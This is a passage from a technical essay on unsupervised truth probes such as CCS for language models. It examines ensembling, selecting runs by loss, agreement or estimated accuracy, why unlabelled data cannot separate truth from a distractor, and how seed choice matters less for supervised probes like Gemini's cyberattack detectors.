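- If each probe finds truth with probability 40% and the same distractor otherwise, the vote follows truth in only 2% of them.

Averaging over many runs helps a lot when the runs fail in unrelated ways. But if individual runs find a distractor slightly more often than the truth, the average will find the distractor nearly every time. In the experiments with planted distractors, the failed runs often shared a feature.

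Canavan and colleagues tested averaging on Llama 3.1 8B. They combined 128 or 256 simpler probes rather than repeated CCS runs, using either untrained random directions or the first principal components of the pair differences. They hoped that one of the predictors might correspond to the truth even if the most salient one did not.

Their main unsupervised method, consensus weighting, combines the probes one at a time:

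1. Use the next probe to label every item in the training set.
2. Compare its labels with those of the ensemble built so far.
3. If they agree on more than half of the items, give the probe a weight of +1. Otherwise give it −1, which reverses its answers.
4. Add its weighted scores to the ensemble, and repeat until no probes remain.

Without the third step, a probe and its inverse would cancel out. The table shows an example with four statements, of which A and B are true and C and D are false. A positive score means "true".

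| | A | B | C | D | Agreement with ensemble so far | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | – | +1 |
| Probe 2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 2 of 4 | −1 |
| Probe 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 3 of 4 | +1 |
| Ensemble | 4 | 2 | −2 | −3 | | |

Once its sign is correct, each probe gets one statement wrong. That statement is different for each probe, so the ensemble gets them all right. The ensemble's sign is still arbitrary, and Canavan and colleagues again used the labels to set it.

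The example works because the probes share only truth. If the data had a stronger feature, the same procedure would align the probes by that feature instead. A rough calculation shows why this happens for random probes. Two probes tend to agree on more than half of the items when their scores are positively correlated, so if the ensemble currently points along $v$, a new direction $w$ gets a positive weight roughly when $w^\top M v$ is positive. Averaged over all possible random directions, the signed addition points along $Mv$. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by $M$ is a standard way to compute the first principal component, so the ensemble drifts towards the PCA probe's direction. With 256 probes in thousands of dimensions, the drift is far from complete, but it favours the most salient feature, whether or not that feature is truth.

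Ensembles of principal components behave differently because the scores of different components are uncorrelated on the training data. Two components therefore often agree on only about half of the items, and the sign of each weight can be almost arbitrary. Combining them may mainly dilute the first component. If that component accounts for 20% of the components' total variance, an ensemble with bell-shaped scores would agree with it on only about 65% of items.

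### Results of the ensembles

When the prompt asked about factual correctness on LIAR, only ensembles of principal components matched correctness better than political leaning. Dilution could explain this. Such an ensemble may still match neither very well.

On Civil Comments, the same kind of ensemble still tracked toxicity when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. Toxicity and sexual explicitness may be harder to separate than leaning and correctness because both concern offensive language, and many components may therefore reflect both.

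Canavan and colleagues also tried weighting the probes by their AUROC on an easier task, labelled number comparisons. The weights grew exponentially with AUROC, so a probe at 0.9 counted about 55 times as much as one at 0.5. In another variant, they rescaled the probes so that those with the greatest variance would not dominate the sum. This made the results worse on the maths problems with a professor's answer, perhaps because it gave many faint and mostly irrelevant directions equal influence. Overall, they found that ensembles improved performance occasionally but not reliably.

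The consensus-weighted ensemble of principal components involves no random draw, so repeating it on the same comments would give the same answers. Those answers would still follow toxicity at least as closely as they follow the feature named in the prompt.

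## Choosing the best run without labels

Averaging uses every run. The alternative is to train many probes and keep one. If each run finds truth with probability $h$, the chance that $N$ runs include at least one good run is

$$1 - (1-h)^N$$

With a hit rate of 50%, ten runs include at least one good run 99.9% of the time. But picking one of the ten at random still gives only a 50% chance of a good one, and training more probes doesn't change this. The table also shows how a majority vote performs if every failed run finds the same distractor.

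| Hit rate | At least one good run in 10 | Random pick | Majority vote of 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 20% | 1% |
| 40% | 99% | 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 60% | 75% |

When 40% of runs are good, voting does worse than picking a run at random, even though at least one run is almost certainly good. To do better, the user needs a measurable property that differs between good and bad runs.

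### Lowest loss

The loss is the obvious candidate for choosing a run. Burns and colleagues trained CCS ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss. For models with both an encoder and a decoder, they also used the loss to decide which part to read, choosing the decoder for T0 and the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA. For UnifiedQA, the encoder was also slightly more accurate.

Choosing the run with the lowest loss is a sensible way to reject runs in which training went wrong, such as those where the probe outputs 0.5 for every text and so has a much higher loss than a good probe. But it does not help when a distractor has a lower loss than truth. In the earlier two-feature example, a distractor 1.5 times as salient as truth has the lower loss, yet 37% of single runs still find truth. If the user does ten runs and keeps the one with the lowest loss, that run finds truth only if all ten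 do, which happens about once in 20,000 attempts.

If truth is the more salient feature by the same factor, the best of ten runs will almost certainly find it, compared with a 63% chance for a single run. The rule therefore turns a modest difference in salience into near certainty, whether or not truth is the more salient feature. In this example, it makes CCS find the same feature as the PCA probe.

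Loss and accuracy can also diverge without a distractor. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to the true half of a pair and 0.7 to the false half. It classifies the pair correctly, but the pair's loss under the originally published formula is $0.6^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.85$. The accurate probes with poor test loss described earlier often behaved like this. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, removing weight decay, which keeps the weights small, made the test loss much worse but reduced accuracy only somewhat.

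The data used to compute the loss also matters. On a small training set, nearly every run can reach a very low loss, so ranking them by training loss may mostly measure how closely each probe fitted that set. Comparing losses on held-out pairs would avoid this and needs no labels. Collin Burns replied to the post that the distinction between training and test data is not essential for an unsupervised method, because a user can train on the same questions that need answers. This is a fair point about getting answers, but it doesn't help rank runs if good and bad probes fit those questions equally well.

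A direct test would be to record the loss and accuracy of every seed and correlate them. Burns and colleagues report accuracy only for the runs they selected, so their results do not show whether the nine rejected runs were less accurate.

Choosing the model that reconstructs sentences best can favor one with worse grammar. This happened in grammar induction, in which a model learns to divide sentences into phrases without seeing parsed examples. Kemal and Lieck (2026), in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, trained small models to compress sentences and then reconstruct them, hoping that grammatical structure would emerge because it compresses well. They continued training one model under different learning-rate schedules. One version lost grammatical structure, giving only 33% of unseen sentences a valid one, yet it reconstructed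 85% of them exactly. Another version reconstructed 72% and gave 80% a valid structure.

High confidence is also an unreliable sign of success. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no objectively right answer, and measured how much of the variance in each method's scores came from the maths problems. A share of 50% would mean the method was equally confident about both. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths problems. A user therefore could not have told from the scores which questions had a right answer.

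### What agreement between runs measures

Another idea is to trust a result that recurs across runs. Researchers have long used this idea to choose the number of clusters in a dataset. They repeat the clustering on different samples and prefer the number that gives the most similar results.

*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) analyses what this procedure measures. It defines the distance between two clusterings as the probability that two randomly chosen points share a cluster in one but not the other. It calls an algorithm stable if the expected distance between its results on two independent samples goes to zero as the samples grow.

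An algorithm is provably stable if it minimizes an objective with a single best solution. With enough data, its results on two samples are both almost as good as the best solution. Because there is only one best solution, both results must be close to it and therefore to each other. An algorithm is provably unstable if the data have a symmetry that turns each best solution into a different one. Neither proof requires the best solution to be the one the user wants.

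Their example uses data spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. Two clusters would be the natural choice. With three, k-means has to split one of the intervals, and the two options are equally good:

- centres at 2, 13 and 15, which split the right-hand interval
- centres at 1, 3 and 14, which split the left-hand interval

The result varies with the sample, which correctly suggests that three is the wrong number of clusters. If the right-hand interval contains slightly more of the data, however, splitting it is always better, so large samples all lead to that split. The result is then stable even though three is still the wrong number.

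Simon (2007), in *Stability of Clustering*, reports that k-means is stable exactly when the best clustering is unique. Ben-David (2008) shows that, without strong assumptions about the data, stability measured on a finite sample is not guaranteed to be close to its true value.

These theorems concern algorithms that find the best solution on each new sample, whereas CCS can stop at a local minimum and a new seed changes only its starting point. But agreement between seeds similarly shows that most starting points lead to one solution, not that the solution is correct. The RTE probes described earlier were nearly identical, yet their accuracy was close to chance. A large gap between the first two eigenvalues has the same limitation.

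### Ranking runs by agreement

Agreement can still help compare runs within a batch if good runs resemble each other and bad runs fail in different ways. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) built a selection method on this assumption in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. They worked with models that compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from it. In a disentangled model, each number corresponds to one property, such as colour or position, rather than a mix of several.

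Seeds matter a great deal in this field. Duan and colleagues cite Locatello and colleagues (2019), who found that measures of disentanglement can vary widely between models trained on the same data with the same settings. Those measures also need labels for the true properties. The method of Duan and colleagues, unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), does not:

1. Train models from several seeds for each setting.
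2. Compare each model with others that have the same setting but different seeds.
3. Score each comparison by how well the numbers in one model match those in the other, ignoring their order and sign.
4. Give each model the median of its comparison scores.

There was a theoretical reason to expect good models to be alike, because earlier work had shown that this type of model behaves locally like PCA and so tends to arrive at the same properties. The evidence that bad models differ was mostly empirical. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) explains why they differ by noting that neural networks tend to develop different internal representations even when they train on the same task.

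UDR's rankings correlated with those of four measures that use labels at 0.54 on average, or 0.60 when it compared models across all settings. The four measures correlated with each other at 0.67, so UDR did nearly as well as one could expect. Even five comparisons per model gave a reasonable ranking. However, the rankings included models with different settings, so some of the correlation may come from recognising good settings rather than good seeds.

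The assumption about bad runs is the weakest part of this method for truth probes. Suppose four of ten CCS runs find truth and six fail, and each run's score is its average agreement with the other nine. Suppose also that the different features the runs find are unrelated, so that probes for any two of them agree on half of the questions. The table shows the scores for two kinds of failure.

| How the six failed runs behave | Score of a truth run | Score of a failed run |
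|---|---|---|
| Each finds a different feature | 67% | 50% |
| All find the same distractor | 67% | 78% |

In the first case, ranking by agreement identifies the truth runs even though they are a minority, which a simple vote might not do. In the second case, it picks the distractor. Duan and colleagues describe a related problem that they call a herd effect. A model's score depends on the other models in the comparison, so UDR cannot detect a single good model among bad ones.

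UDR also had an easier goal than finding truth. It accepts different descriptions of the same property, such as colour described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and Duan and colleagues count this as an advantage. But a user looking for truth needs one particular feature, and a method that accepts any feature the runs agree on may return a different one.

Kemal and Lieck tested more directly whether agreement can separate good seeds from bad ones. They trained batches of 24 models with identical settings and data. Depending only on the seed, a model gave valid structures to anywhere from 1% to 100% of unseen sentences. They scored each model by how often it gave exactly the same structure as the other models in its batch. Across 96 models, the rank correlation between this score and the share of valid structures was 0.86.

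Despite this high correlation, the top-ranked model was often not the best. Over four batches, an average of 80% of the top-ranked model's structures were valid, and only 56% were in the worst batch. Combining each batch's eight highest-ranked models phrase by phrase raised the average to 92% and the minimum to 87%. Agreement was therefore good at excluding failures but less good at finding the best run.

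Across the seven batches Kemal and Lieck trained, combining the top eight models instead of all 24 raised the worst result from 63% to 84% but lowered one strong batch from 97% to 87%. They chose eight after seeing results scored against the correct grammar. When they instead tuned the rule on a different grammar and applied it to this one, the average over the first four batches fell from 92% to 88%. They warn that the combined result keeps any error the selected models share.

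Agreement probably worked well here because a sentence can be parsed wrongly in many ways. An eight-word sentence has 429 possible binary structures, so two models that fail for unrelated reasons will seldom give the same one. Agreement is probably weaker evidence for truth probes, because they choose between only two answers and the experiments with planted distractors show that many failed runs can find the same feature.

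UDR has also been useful for language-model activations. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) notes that there appears to be no unsupervised way to tell good seeds from bad, but uses UDR to choose settings for a method that looks for directions representing individual concepts. UDR scores typically correlated with how well the method recovered known concepts. This is encouraging for finding concepts in general, but the paper does not test whether agreement between runs favours truth over a competing concept.

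### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The pattern of agreement between predictors can sometimes reveal their accuracies. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) shows how this works when the predictors make independent errors.

Let $y$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $f_i$ be probe $i$'s answer, coded the same way. The product $f_i y$ is +1 when the probe is right and −1 when it is wrong. If the probe's accuracy is $\pi_i$, the average of this product is

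$$a_i = \pi_i - (1 - \pi_i) = 2\pi_i - 1$$

The user cannot compute $a_i$ without knowing $y$. But $y^2 = 1$, so for any two probes

$$f_i f_j = (f_i y)(f_j y)$$

The left side needs no labels. If the two probes' errors are independent, the average of the right side is the product of the two separate averages. Writing $q_{ij}$ for the average of $f_i f_j$, this gives

$$q_{ij} = a_i a_j$$

Three probes provide three such equations, enough to find the three unknowns. For example, probes with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have $a_1 = 0.8$, $a_2 = 0.6$ and $a_3 = 0.4$. The user sees only how often each pair agrees, and $q_{ij}$ is twice that rate minus one.

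| Probes | Agreement | $q_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two equations that contain $a_1$ and dividing by the third gives

$$a_1^2 = \frac{q_{12}\,q_{13}}{q_{23}} = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

so $a_1 = 0.8$ and the first probe's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the others. With 400 questions instead of unlimited data, the estimate for the first probe would typically be off by about 4 percentage points.

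The square root could also be negative, in which case the accuracies would be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. This is the familiar problem of deciding which end is "true". Parisi and colleagues resolve it by assuming that most predictors are better than random. They also prove a more general version for unequal numbers of true and false statements, where an unknown imbalance affects the estimated accuracies but not the ranking. With many predictors, they compute the ranking from the leading eigenvector of the matrix of these products and use its entries as weights in a vote.

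The method works well when its assumptions hold. In simulations with 100 predictors, 600 questions and accuracies between 30% and 80%, it ranked the most accurate predictor first at least 80% of the time and in the top five more than 99% of the time. In some of Parisi and colleagues' real datasets, many predictors made identical errors, which violated the independence assumption.

CCS runs are likely to violate the assumption of independent errors, since they all read the same activations. Three copies of a probe with 70% accuracy would agree on every question, so every agreement rate $q_{ij}$ would be 1 and the estimated accuracy would be 100%. If the runs share the language model's mistakes but otherwise err independently, the method estimates how often each probe matches the answer the language model represents as true. A truth-finding method should arguably measure this, but users may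 mistake it for how often the probe's answers are correct.

A shared distractor causes a more serious problem, because the derivation doesn't require $y$ to be truth. If all three probes track Alice's opinion with independent errors, the same equations hold with her opinion as $y$. The agreement rates could again be 74%, 66% and 62%, and the method would correctly give accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for predicting Alice's opinion.

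Parisi and colleagues also analyse a mixture in which some predictors, which they call a cartel, predict a target other than truth. If this target is unrelated to truth, the matrix has one eigenvector for each group. When true and false statements are equally common, each group's eigenvalue is the sum of $(2\pi_i - 1)^2$ over its members, where $\pi_i$ is now a member's accuracy on its group's target. The group with the larger sum determines the vote.

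This improves on majority voting when the cartel is small, because the method can ignore the cartel almost completely. In the simulations, it still made nearly perfect predictions when 20% of the predictors belonged to a cartel. But the method can also follow a smaller group if that group is more accurate on its own target. Suppose six CCS runs find truth with 80% accuracy and four find a distractor with 95% accuracy. The sum is $6 \times 0.6^2 = 2.16$ for truth and $4 \times 0.9^2 = 3.24$ for the distractor. The method would follow the four distractor probes and, with enough data, give the other six no weight, whereas a majority vote would probably have favoured truth.

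### Why unlabelled data are not enough

These rules cannot distinguish truth from another feature with identical statistics, and no other calculation on the unlabelled data can either. Suppose a model represents two features, $F$ and $G$, that are equally salient and equally balanced, and that each take opposite values in the two halves of every pair. The unlabelled data are the same whether $F$ is truth and $G$ is a distractor or the reverse.

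A rule that uses only these data must pick $F$ with the same probability $p$ in both cases, so it is right with probability $p$ in the first and $1-p$ in the second. At least one of these probabilities is no more than one half, so no such rule can guarantee more than a one-half chance of being right. This holds for any combination of losses, agreement rates and eigenvalues, and for any number of runs.

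Duan and colleagues describe a similar result from research on disentanglement. The standard training objective is based on the assumption that the numbers in a model's list follow a distribution that looks the same after any rotation. Rotating a disentangled model's numbers therefore mixes the properties together without changing how well the model fits the data. Disentangling still works in practice because details of how researchers build the models act as an extra assumption that favours some solutions over others.

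Real features rarely have identical statistics, so a selection rule can succeed if it measures a statistic on which truth differs from the other features a run might find. But whoever designs the rule has to assume whether truth scores higher or lower on that statistic.

| Selection rule | Assumption that makes it work |
|---|---|
| Lowest loss | Truth satisfies the loss better than any distractor |
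| Majority vote | More runs find truth than any other feature |
| Ranking by agreement | Failed runs agree with each other less than good runs do |
| Estimated accuracies | Errors are independent, and the runs that track truth outweigh any other group |

Stopping an ICM search at its highest score would similarly assume that the correct labels are the most predictable. A user can test such assumptions only on questions with known answers, but unsupervised methods are needed for questions without them.

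### Assumptions that might separate truth from a distractor

One promising assumption is that truth is the same feature across many tasks, while distractors are often specific to one. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each of their datasets and tested it on all the others. Accuracy was usually about as good as when they trained and tested on the same dataset. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, slightly above the average without transfer. Training one probe on all the datasets together hardly changed the average but raised T0's accuracy from 77.6% to 84.8%.

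They used labels to measure how well the probes transferred, but a user could apply the same idea without labels. For example, the user could keep only probes that also have a low loss on other datasets, or that give the same answers as probes trained on those datasets. This should reject a probe that distinguishes "Banana" from "Shed", because other datasets do not contain those words. It would not reject a probe that detects a feature found in every dataset, such as whether most people would accept an answer.

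The user could also add labels from an easier task, assuming that truth is the same feature on easy and hard questions. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on hard questions and a supervised loss on labelled easy ones. They hoped that the unlabelled data would reveal the salient features and the labels would exclude the wrong ones. This sometimes helped, but not reliably.

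Labels can help choose between runs only on questions where the runs disagree, and people may be unable to answer those. Comparing the runs' answers would at least show which questions to label.

Another option is to test each run's probe against more logical rules. CCS checks only that a statement and its negation receive opposite answers, but truth must satisfy many other rules. For example, "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, and "A or B" is false only if both parts are false. A probe that answers combined statements arbitrarily, with a 50% chance of passing each of 20 independent checks, has about a one in a million chance of passing them all. Features such as pleasantness should also fail some of these checks, since joining a pleasant falsehood to a pleasant truth makes a sentence that is pleasant but false.

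These rules would not exclude another consistent set of beliefs, such as those of a well-informed but mistaken expert. A good probe might also fail the checks because the language model cannot evaluate complicated sentences. Canavan and colleagues say more sophisticated consistency rules might work better, but they did not test any.

### Choosing among supervised probes

The choice of seed matters much less when the training data have labels. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each type of probe, they trained with 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest loss on a separate labelled validation set. This loss is a weighted average of error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for ordinary requests.

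Compared with the seed with the median validation loss, the chosen seed reduced test loss by 0.008 on average, or 0.8 percentage points of weighted error. For half of the probe types, the reduction was 0.003 or less. The type of probe mattered much more. With median seeds, test loss was 0.064 for a simple linear probe and 0.025 for the best type. Kramár and colleagues therefore advise putting more effort into probe design than into trying many seeds.

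The measures are not directly comparable, but the contrast with CCS is large. On EntailmentBank, changing the CCS seed could lower accuracy from 94% to 48%. Supervised probes can also end at different solutions, especially if they are non-linear, but the labels give every run the same target. A poor seed usually makes a supervised cyberattack probe slightly worse at its task, but it can make a CCS probe detect something other than truth.

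Even when labels were used to choose a seed, the best seed on the test set was often much better than the chosen one. Kramár and colleagues had deliberately used different kinds of prompts for validation and testing, and they suggest that a better mix of validation data might have narrowed this gap. A user who selects CCS runs with labels from easier questions would face the same problem and could lose far more accuracy.
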